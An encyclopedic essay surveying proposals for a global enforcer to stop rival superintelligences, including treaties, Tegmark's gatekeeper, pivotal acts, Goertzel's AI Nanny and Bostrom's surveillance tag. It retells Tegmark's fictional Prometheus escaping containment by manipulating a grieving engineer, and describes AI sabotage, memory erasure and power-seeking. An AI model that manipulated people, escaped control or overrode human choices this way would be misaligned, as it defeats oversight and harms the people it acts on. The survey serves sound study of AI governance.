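# The surveillance and control needed to prevent a rival superintelligence

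## The question and the background it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though it is the stated goal of many AI companies. Some writers propose that a single authority should stop everyone else from building one. The authority might be a superintelligent machine, a world government or a coalition of states. It would have to find the people and computers capable of producing a superintelligence, block access to what they would need, and break up projects that went ahead anyway. Writers disagree about how much surveillance and control this would take, and about whether people living under such an authority would still govern themselves.

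### One success is enough

An enforcer trying to prevent a rival superintelligence must fail less often than enforcers ordinarily do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which condenses a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research nonprofit that wants a halt), opens with the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI by present methods. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), concludes that a halt must therefore cover every country. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

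Most laws can serve their purpose even when some violations go unpunished. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that human agencies have limited time and staff, so they detect and punish only some offences. A tax authority that misses some evasion still funds the state. But a ban on building a rival superintelligence can fail completely if the enforcer misses a single attempt. Suppose people make 100 serious attempts over the life of the regime, and the enforcer has a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that it stops them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To hold the total risk of failure to 1%, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 10,000.

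The chance of at least one failure also grows with time. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark calculates that if the risk of accidental nuclear war is one in a thousand per year, the chance of at least one such war within 10,000 years is about 99.995%. The same kind of calculation applies to an enforcer that has to last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues have in mind a shorter halt, lasting "potentially decades", with conditions for ending it such as a years-long record of solved safety problems.

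The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and their number is fixed, which may not hold. One stolen method could improve the odds of many later attempts, and a credible regime would deter some attempts. The arithmetic also assumes that nobody can contain a superintelligence once it is complete. That is plausible when the enforcer is a group of governments, but less obvious when the enforcer is a superintelligence with a long head start, which might still overpower a newcomer. So human enforcers have the greatest need for a perfect record, and they also have weaker tools.

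### Gatekeepers, rivals and singletons

Tegmark uses the term "gatekeeper" for a superintelligence built only to prevent another one, interfering as little as necessary. It leaves people to run everything else, and Tegmark notes that it would not stop them from causing great suffering or going extinct. The "benevolent dictator" AI in another of his scenarios also bans building a second superintelligence, but it is not a gatekeeper because it governs all of life on Earth and also bans weapons and harming others.

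To the enforcer, a rival is any other superintelligence, hostile or not, whoever or whatever builds it. A superintelligence that a hospital consortium built to cure cancer would count, and the enforcer would have to stop it too.

Singleton is the broadest of the terms. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must have the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. Whether a gatekeeper qualifies depends on how one reads "ability". A gatekeeper would levy no taxes, but a system able to stop every rival on the planet could presumably levy them if its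 goals were different. Bostrom allows for this case, writing that a machine singleton might act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions and remain almost undetectable in daily life.

### Why anyone wants a rival prevented

The first reason Scher and colleagues give is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A modern AI system's behaviour emerges from an automated process that sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical values, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can identify a system's goals by reading those values, or give it a goal by adjusting them by hand. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might permanently disempower humanity. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to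 outperform humans at every task. The survey records opinions, and most respondents gave a lower probability.

The risk of war is another reason. Scher and colleagues warn that AI capabilities could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt states to strike first. Bostrom worries more generally that a world with many independent powers at the top may have no way to call off an arms race, and that if each power has its own superintelligence, the systems themselves could become the parties to the conflict. A further reason is misuse, in which an owner asks for a biological weapon or a large cyberattack and the system complies.

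These reasons favour different enforcers. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, building a gatekeeper is as dangerous as building a rival, so Scher and colleagues would prohibit the first superintelligence as well as all later ones. Someone who worries mainly about war or misuse can accept one superintelligence if there is someone who can be trusted to control it. Preventing rivals does not show that an enforcer is benign. Scher and colleagues say that one way a misaligned AI might cause human extinction is by deliberately attacking people to keep them from making competing AIs.

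The British mathematician Irving Good argued in 1965, in a passage that Tegmark quotes, that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, an enforcer might have very little time between the first sign of a successful project and the arrival of a system it could no longer stop.

### Compute, and what there is to control

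Training is the automated process that produces an AI model. It requires a large amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, and the processing power these chips supply is called compute. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). Their draft would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

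AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that cost roughly $31,000 in 2025. Many proposals concentrate on hardware partly because the chips are expensive and specialised, few companies make them, and developers need thousands of them for the most advanced training.

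Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer machines than training one. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that bans large training runs but leaves inference free, on the grounds that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Once somebody has trained a model that is, inspectors also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters that can run the model. A regime that starts after that point therefore has to be more intrusive than one that starts before it.

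The remaining term, algorithmic efficiency, is the most troublesome for the enforcer. It refers to how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 1,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 12 in four years. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the level of compute at which a given control stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

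### Watching, denying and intervening

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a control regime must cover any capacity large enough to violate an agreement. The enforcement footprint is everything an enforcer must watch, restrict or do to meet that standard. Koopmanschap and Barten sort this work by the state of the hardware: stopping people from acquiring it outside the regime, finding what is already outside, and keeping what is inside from getting out. For the question of self-government, it is more useful to sort the work by what the enforcer does to people: watching, denying and intervening.

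An enforcer can watch machines, research or people. Scher and colleagues would have states find AI chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. To monitor research, states would also interview the scientists able to advance the field, whom the paper estimates at thousands or tens of thousands. At the other extreme, in the scenario Tegmark calls "1984", a human-led state keeps everyone in the world under surveillance so that nobody can work towards superintelligence.

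Denying a project means withholding what it needs. Export controls do this for chips and the equipment that makes them. Knowledge is harder to withhold, and a ban on research also affects scientists who don't want to build anything dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) separates controlled research, which scientists may do under monitoring, from banned research. An enforcer might also deny a project skilled people by forbidding them to do the work or preventing them from travelling to it. The first article of one treaty, reproduced in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), forbids both superintelligence and activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce a superintelligence.

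When a project goes ahead anyway, the enforcer has to intervene. Tegmark's gatekeeper would try persuasion, the gentlest means, before sabotage. States would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Beyond those, Scher and colleagues would let them "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project by other available means, which could include destroying a data centre.

An enforcer can, to some extent, do less of one of these activities by doing more of another. Scher and colleagues consider scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the rules might then need a decade or more to rebuild, so others would have plenty of time to intervene even with less monitoring. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using present AI systems, and accepted that this would require more monitoring. Their proposed ban on research involves a similar tradeoff. If algorithms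 kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict the work of some thousands of scientists partly to avoid inspecting everyone else's homes.

### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom first published remarks on singletons in 2002 and a fuller journal article in 2006. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a machine guardian might be humanity's best path. He developed the idea in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), which describes a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers. The system would hold off the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, forever or until people understood how to bring it about well. *Narrow AI Nanny* objects that such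 a guardian would itself be hard to control and proposes a surveillance state that runs on narrower AI.

Tegmark's gatekeeper followed in 2017. A footnote in his book credits the idea to Anthony Aguirre, who has since argued for a ban that does not depend on a machine guardian. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025) calls for preventing the development of both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. In late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), some 68,000 people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025.

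According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it is still disputed whether states could verify compliance with any such treaty and, if they could, whether they would accept the monitoring. Tegmark's scenario is the most hopeful, with a superintelligence that could stop rivals with very little interference. Goertzel and others expect that an enforcer would have to watch everyone. The treaty drafters think that controlling chips and research would be enough, at least if it began soon. Critics of all these schemes hold that no single power should be responsible for preventing all rivals.

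## The view that a superintelligence could stop rivals with very little interference

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark introduces the gatekeeper as a fix for a future he takes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*. In that future, robots make almost everything for free, people run their own affairs, and nobody has built a superintelligence. But Vertebrane, a network of brain implants, keeps improving, and some people live almost entirely in its virtual worlds. Tegmark thinks such a society could end up creating a superintelligence, either because Vertebrane becomes one or because people copy their minds into computers and keep expanding them. A gatekeeper would prevent this and leave people in charge of everything else.

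A gatekeeper would have to watch more than AI laboratories, because a rival might grow out of a consumer product or an enhanced human being.

### The goal and the measures

The gatekeeper's builders would have to give it a goal, including the instruction to interfere as little as necessary, that would stay intact as the system redesigned itself and became superintelligent. The gatekeeper would then use the least intrusive surveillance technology possible to look for people trying to build a rival.

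Tegmark's gatekeeper, a superintelligence that prevents rivals, might begin by spreading cultural ideas that praise human self-determination and the avoidance of superintelligence. If researchers went ahead anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps without their ever noticing. In Tegmark's example, it uses nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) to erase their progress from their computers and their memories.

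"As little as necessary" is hard to define. Tegmark orders the measures by how harshly they treat each person, but the gentlest one also affects the most people. A campaign to change attitudes to AI would influence billions of people, while erasing a month of memories from twenty scientists would do something much worse to each of them. The builders would have to tell the gatekeeper how to weigh the number of people affected against the harm to each.

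The gatekeeper's builders would also have to tell it how much risk to accept. They could tell it to interfere as little as possible while keeping the chance of a rival below a limit, say one in a million. Or they could tell it to make that chance as small as possible, and to minimize interference only when choosing between equally safe options. Under the second instruction, the gatekeeper would put a camera in every room if cameras lowered the risk even slightly. Under the first, a stricter limit would usually require more interference and could never require less. So if the gatekeeper is to mostly leave people alone, its builders must accept some chance of failure, even though a single failure could be final.

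### Why more intelligence might mean less interference

Human enforcers use broad measures, such as licensing, searches and bans on whole categories of equipment, partly because they can't identify the few people they are worried about. An enforcer that could identify them would need general rules much less.

Tegmark illustrates this kind of inference in a story about Prometheus, an AI system that a company team called the Omegas builds in secret. The Omegas give Prometheus a stored copy of much of the web but keep it off the internet, and they have a rule against telling it anything about themselves. Prometheus still identifies a team member named Steve from his typing rhythm and a few unusual errors that match his writing online. It works out that his wife recently died, simulates her on the screen, and persuades him to connect her old laptop to the terminal, which gives it a way to escape.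 A gatekeeper with the same abilities could identify a researcher from similarly small clues and would have a good idea of how to talk them out of a project.

The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that real people would be so easy to persuade. The identification step is more believable, since security software already recognises people by how they type.

An enforcer that noticed and stopped projects early would also seldom need harsh measures. In its first weeks, a project may be a few people with an idea, and a job offer could end it. Once the project has thousands of chips and a working system, stopping it may require destroying a building.

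A more capable enforcer might also allow more advanced systems. Regulators who don't know where the danger begins need a wide safety margin. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs even a quarter the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a model already in use. Tegmark's gatekeeper permits helper robots only slightly less intelligent than humans, as well as people who have merged with machines. To allow these, it would have to judge precisely how close each one was to the limit and respond quickly when one crossed it.

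The Omegas' project is a good test of whether a gatekeeper could do its job. Their computers have no internet connection and stand in a building that blocks radio signals, and the team's families think they are on a company retreat. The team starts Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has produced an improved version of itself, and by nightfall they are using version 10. A gatekeeper that waited for signs of a superintelligence would have had a few days at most. To be safe, it would have had to notice the preparations, including the purchase of the computers, the shell companies, and the thousands of false online accounts the team had opened over several months.

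Tegmark thinks it would be hard to hide a project as large as the Omegas' from state surveillance even today, and that AI progress may make it harder still. His argument gives less reassurance about detecting a project that needs only one room and a few machines.

### What the gatekeeper would cost

Tegmark imagines that some people would support a gatekeeper because it would keep humans in charge and protect them from the dangers of other superintelligences. He also expects support from religious people who think it wrong to build a machine with godlike powers, though a gatekeeper would itself be such a machine.

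He writes that critics could call the gatekeeper terrible because it might permanently curtail humanity's potential. If people needed a superintelligence's help to spread life through the cosmos, they might remain in the Solar System forever. Another objection is that the gatekeeper would be indifferent to human suffering and extinction. Even if it foresaw a nuclear war or an engineered plague years ahead, it would do nothing unless the disaster made a rival more likely.

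Tegmark's "protector god" scenario describes a more caring guardian, an AI that secretly steers people away from disasters. He notes that, apart from the hiding, it resembles Goertzel's AI Nanny. But the more such a system tried to prevent, the more it would have to watch. Tegmark also suggests that a hidden guardian might hold back human technology so that people could not detect it. A gatekeeper that relied on secret sabotage would have the same reason to do so.

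*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, lists a permanent halt to technological progress as a result of having a gatekeeper. "Halt" is probably too strong, because people could go on doing science at a human pace with help from very capable robots. They would lose whatever only a superintelligence could discover, and nobody knows how much that is.

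The larger drawback may be that the gatekeeper's ban is permanent. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose has conditions for ending it, but the gatekeeper's goal has none, and its builders would have designed the goal to resist change. If a later generation solved the safety problems and wanted a superintelligence, the gatekeeper would still stop them. Builders could add a release condition, such as proof that a new system was safe, but then the goal would no longer be simple, the gatekeeper would have to judge the proof, and people would have a reason to deceive it.

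### The same ban, enforced with bracelets

The "benevolent dictator" in another of Tegmark's scenarios also forbids rivals, but it enforces the ban by watching everyone all the time. Everyone wears a security bracelet or has an implant that does the same things. The bracelet transmits the wearer's location, health and any conversations it picks up. It can deliver electric shocks or inject chemicals that cause pain or paralysis, and it kills a wearer who tries to remove it without permission. If one of two people in the same place cries for help and the bracelets register the movements of a fight, the system can disable the attacker immediately.

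Life under this system is otherwise comfortable. The dictator has ended poverty and disease, and people can move between regions with different local rules, though the bans on harming others and on building a rival apply everywhere. Most people approve of the arrangement. Some scientists dislike the ban on rivals, and people who want more say over their society keep quiet because they know a challenge would be suicidal.

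The dictator and the gatekeeper are both superintelligent, but the dictator watches people more, largely because it also enforces other rules. To stop an assault, an enforcer has to know what two particular people are doing at that moment. Building a superintelligence normally takes preparation, equipment and skilled people, so an enforcer looking only for that could check far less often and ignore most of what people do. The gatekeeper's narrow goal therefore lets it watch less. We don't know how much less, because Tegmark stipulates how much each system watches and does not work out how much surveillance a ban on rivals would need.

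### A single act in place of a permanent guard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has described a version in which the interference would be drastic but brief. He uses the term "pivotal act" for a single large action, taken with advanced AI, that removes the danger from other AI projects. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes the strict definition from Arbital, an online reference work, which is an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". It warns against using the term more loosely.

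The best-known example comes from a 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. As Issa Rice's wiki page *Pivotal act* records it, a developer would build nanosystems that copy themselves and work in the open air, and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips developers use to train most advanced AI. The same page gives an example that would not obviously qualify: an AI that makes dramatic progress in proving theorems without explaining them to people. It is unclear how anyone could use such an AI to stop other projects.

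A pivotal act appears to require less of its builders than a gatekeeper does. The AI would need to do one job safely rather than keep the right goal for thousands of years. People could then use the extra time to learn how to build a superintelligence safely.

Yudkowsky says he uses "melt all GPUs" as an example of a pivotal act because it is unrealistic. He expects any real pivotal act to fall outside what people consider acceptable to discuss, and this example lets him describe how drastic one would be and then explain why nobody should do this particular thing. The machines would have to move through the open environment of the entire Earth, find every GPU farm, and avoid harming people or vital infrastructure. He thinks getting an AI to do that safely is a much harder alignment problem than getting it to perform the easiest pivotal act he can think of. He also can't see any present owner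 of a large AI company, or its government, knowingly agreeing to a pivotal act. He thinks this political problem looks much less impossible than alignment, but says he doesn't know how to solve it.

Yudkowsky also chose such a violent example because, he said, vague proposals easily sound less frightening than they are. Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues against planning pivotal acts and describes gentler-sounding alternatives. One is an "immune system" for AI, which combines a more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that shut down any infrastructure that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would monitor every computer in the world and what violence they would use against countries that refused. The same questions apply to Tegmark's "least intrusive" surveillance, which sounds mild partly because he doesn't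 say what it consists of.

### What happens when people rebuild the chips

Melting the world's GPUs once would only delay AI development until factories made more. Yudkowsky accepts this and requires that the nanomachines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. Development would then stop until somebody decided to lift the ban.

People who have debated the example with him object that this condition turns the single act into permanent policing. Something has to remain in the world to stop new systems, and it has to decide what to look for. Ordinary processors can do much of the work that GPUs do, though usually less efficiently, and people can pool many home computers over the internet. Chip designers could study how the nanomachines recognise a GPU and build an AI chip that they would miss. A fixed rule would gradually fail, and an enforcer that could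 revise it would have to keep using judgement for as long as the ban lasted.

Falling compute requirements would undermine the one-GPU limit even if nobody cheated. If requirements fall threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a project that needs 1,000 H100-equivalents today would need only one in a little over six years. Progress would presumably slow if researchers had only one GPU each, but the limit would still be temporary.

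The team doing the policing would also need protection, because it could expect governments to come after it for destroying other people's property across the world. Some critics conclude that it would have to become a world government itself. Others suggest nanomachines that are very hard to eradicate and do nothing except destroy GPUs. This would avoid a world government, but chip designers could still get around the definition of a GPU. Defenders of the plan answer that a team able to melt every GPU on Earth could take further action when necessary. This is plausible, but that further action would be the policing that the critics describe.

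A milder proposal openly accepts that the work of stopping rivals would be ongoing. In the discussion of Critch's essay, another commenter suggests using advanced AI to run fast computer copies of the best human thinkers. Thousands of these copies could follow AI progress around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale. In effect, they would be a gatekeeper. A pivotal act differs in that its supporters intend the restriction to end.

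### Sensors and means of action

Another objection to the whole approach is that an enforcer, however intelligent, needs sensors to learn what people are doing and some physical means of stopping them. It needs both wherever somebody might build a rival, including in a basement in a distant city.

The objection is weakest where people already produce a lot of data. Tegmark points out that a superintelligence with access to existing emails, phone calls, card payments, traffic cameras and phone-mast records would know a great deal about what most people were doing. It could also act through existing means, by breaking into networked computers or, as in the story about Steve, getting a person to act for it.

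An isolated project is much harder to reach. A gatekeeper could find the Omegas' building through records of deliveries and electricity use, but those records might look the same as a hospital's or a film studio's. If they were identical, even a superintelligence could not use them to tell the buildings apart, and the gatekeeper would need a person or device inside. To erase a researcher's memories, it would need devices that could enter the researcher's brain. Nobody has built such devices, but Tegmark assumes them when he gives the gatekeeper almost unlimited access to technology.

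A superintelligence might well invent such devices, but it would still have to manufacture them and spread them across the planet before the first hidden project succeeded. Enforcement in Tegmark's scenario would be hard to notice, but the system behind it would be very large. The world would be full of invisible machines that can enter any brain, even if the gatekeeper used them only twice a century.

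Distance is another difficulty, because a message takes about 0.1 seconds to cross the Earth and return, by Tegmark's estimate. In that time, a small AI performing one operation every billionth of a second would complete 100 million operations. If a human thought takes about 0.1 seconds, a person would need roughly four months to have that many thoughts. Tegmark compares asking a planet-wide AI for permission to sending letters across the Atlantic in Columbus's day. Most enforcement could tolerate a 0.1-second delay, but the delay might be too long for stopping a fast-improving rival. In that case, the gatekeeper would need local parts that could make decisions on their own.

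Those parts would have to be very capable, and the gatekeeper would have to keep them loyal. In Tegmark's story, Prometheus has to ensure before it escapes that none of its parts will revolt. A local part that acquired its own goals could become the rival that the gatekeeper exists to prevent. Settling other stars would make loyalty harder to maintain, because a message to the nearest one takes more than four years, so every settlement would need its own enforcer.

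### Which parts of the footprint could shrink

Greater intelligence would help most by reducing wrongful suspicion. Suppose 10,000 organisations own enough computers to build a rival and ten of them are secretly trying. An inspector who flags 99% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent will flag about ten guilty organisations and 500 innocent ones. A better analyst might flag only 0.1% of the innocent, or about ten organisations, if the records contained enough information to clear the other 490.

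Both analysts, however, need records from all 10,000. Better inference can get more out of each record, so an enforcer might collect fewer kinds of them, but it would still need some information about every place where a rival could arise. The number of such places grows as the computing power needed to build one falls. An intelligent enforcer could also intervene rarely and gently, but it must be able to intervene everywhere. It might not need export controls or broad research bans if it could reliably stop the few dangerous projects.

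The burden of overseeing the enforcer might grow. People can inspect a treaty organisation, read its budget and dismiss its director, but they would have no comparable way to check that a gatekeeper was using its access only for its stated purpose, especially if it could edit memories. The more capable it was, the more they would have to rely on its builders having given it the right goal the first time.

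## The view that everyone would have to be watched

Tegmark does not specify how much his gatekeeper would have to watch. Goertzel's AI Nanny, which he described in 2011, would have access to "powerful worldwide surveillance systems" covering the internet and the physical world. Writers who think everyone would have to be watched expect technology to put dangerous projects within reach of so many people that an enforcer could not know in advance whom to watch.

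### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel calls the AI nanny mildly superhuman, though he suggests it might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would control a large force of robots and connect to cars, robot factories and the automation systems in homes and other buildings, so it could act almost anywhere. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals and against rapidly changing itself, and the second would keep its intelligence nearly fixed.

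Those goals go well beyond stopping a rival. The nanny would help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and it would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do so. That could include an engineered virus, so the nanny would have to watch biology laboratories as well as computers. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Goertzel doesn't rank these goals, so it is unclear whether the nanny would stop watching people or overrule them if most came to oppose the surveillance.

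Goertzel's AI nanny would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a limit he admits is somewhat arbitrary. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. If people still didn't know how to create a good superintelligence after 200 years, they could start the nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they learned how after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel thinks this would be tolerable, since the nanny would keep them alive and comfortable.

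### The premises behind it

Goertzel rests his case on five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans are losing the ability to monitor technology worldwide and head off dangerous events.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would probably bring about a good Singularity.
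5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

The case for watching everyone depends on the claim that causing damage is getting easier. If only large, expensive projects could do great harm, inspectors could watch those projects and leave everyone else alone. The claim about monitoring explains why the watcher should be a machine, and the last two premises explain why it should be a limited machine that eventually gives up power.

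Goertzel presumably means that governments can't hold back technologies on their own, since the nanny would also hold some back. He argues that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He also thinks regulators are too slow to enforce a narrower ban.

Goertzel bases his claim that damage is getting easier on a general trend, and he sees no reason to expect it to stop. He asks what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do if they teamed up with terrorists. But a trend across technology as a whole doesn't show that a small group will be able to build a superintelligence. That depends on how much hardware a rival needs, which Goertzel doesn't estimate.

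### Objections to the nanny

Goertzel concedes that installing a nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would impose it without asking permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. He expects cooperation to become much easier once leaders see the risks clearly. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) doubt that a world government would form peacefully under current conditions, but think it might after a visible disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that devastated infrastructure. Even then, they suggest, most countries might join voluntarily and use force against those that refused.

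Another objection is that the nanny might not recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. Goertzel answers that the nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. This is a good answer if people work unaided, but people trying to build a rival would use AI tools. If those tools were nearly as capable as the nanny, its advantage would be small, and it couldn't quickly make itself smarter in response because its builders would have inhibited that. It would probably also have to limit the AI systems that people use for ordinary work.

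Missing a rival could also make the nanny less safe. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that the argument applies to systems competing with others of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such competitors unless one got past its defences. If one did, this reason to expect the nanny to behave safely would no longer hold.

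The most serious objection is that a nanny may not be easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If so, the nanny couldn't buy much time for solving them, because its builders would need most of the solutions before they switched it on.

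Goertzel's best reply is that the nanny would not have to keep its goals while radically redesigning itself, which he considers a very thorny problem. This removes one large difficulty, but the builders would still have to specify the goals correctly, and he admits that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He hopes that instructing the nanny to be open to correction would help, but accepts that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw just after the launch and has no way to undo it.

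He also expected designers to write explicit goals into the first advanced AI systems, and thought it would be harder to make a nanny from a system its designers understood poorly. Modern systems, whose goals nobody can set by hand, are much closer to that harder case, so the objection is probably stronger now than when he replied to it.

### A police force without a superintelligence

Alexey Turchin accepts much of this objection in *Narrow AI Nanny*. He assumes that nobody knows how to build a safe self-improving superintelligence, so he would instead use narrow AI, which does particular tasks very well but lacks general intelligence. Its power would come largely from access to huge amounts of data, and human officials would remain in charge.

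This "AI Police" would identify researchers and companies doing banned work, put monitoring tools in every research centre capable of it, and look for early signs of dangerous activity. Turchin models it on a system that New Orleans police used to analyse social network activity and pick out potential criminals for closer monitoring. He says the AI Police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but with no blind spots. He worries that overcentralised systems often have a blind spot at their own centre, and suggests that a more open, decentralised design might avoid it.

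Turchin thinks an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower is most likely to set up the police. It would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other states and take over the world. Then it would ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly along some safe path. The advantage might last no more than a year, so the agency would have to act quickly. It could start a world war if it overestimated its advantage. Even if it succeeded, it might create a global totalitarian state, or corrupt officials might use the system for their own profit.

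He says this plan is "not what we recommend" and calls it potentially immoral. He presents it as what a hypothetical rational agent would do. He would prefer all countries to form a United Nations committee to prevent global risks, but he thinks the committee would need AI Police too.

Turchin's proposal is safer in that a narrow system is much less likely to form plans of its own. The remaining danger comes from the officials who run it. Citizens can normally hope to remove bad officials, but a police force with no blind spots would see them organising to do it.

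The proposal also relies on narrow AI advancing while general AI lags behind. General-purpose models have improved so much since Turchin wrote that a police force restricted to narrow systems might be less capable than the companies it had to inspect. Turchin and colleagues describe a range of possible nannies, from a surveillance network with little intelligence up to Goertzel's version. They hope for a system strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control, though it isn't clear that such a system is possible.

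### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a more general argument about when a society would have to watch everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something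 at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
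| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first survives |
| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | "Worse global warming": the climate is far more sensitive to emissions |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people use it in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet |

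Bostrom's "easy nukes" example shows why restricting materials can fail. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom attributes the small number of nuclear states, nine at the time, partly to treaties and nonproliferation efforts. He imagines that a bomb instead needs only glass, a metal object and a battery. A government might ban physics research, but researchers would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and shards of glass would remain scattered across the landscape. Eventually it would be raiding homes and paying informants to find once-common kitchen items.

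Deterrence would fail as well, because some attackers wouldn't care about being caught. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut the risk from an unknown future weapon by only 5% or 10%. If such a weapon might require anywhere from one attacker to a million to devastate civilisation, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely, then halving the number of attackers is a change of only about 0.3 of a step. That lowers the probability of disaster by about five percentage points.

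Bostrom concludes that in such a world, states would have to be able to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in many directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI systems classify what the wearer is doing from their hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI systems and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose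 the Orwellian name as a reminder of how else a government might use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. The $140 is a condition in his argument, not an estimate of what a tag would cost. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1% of world GDP when adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

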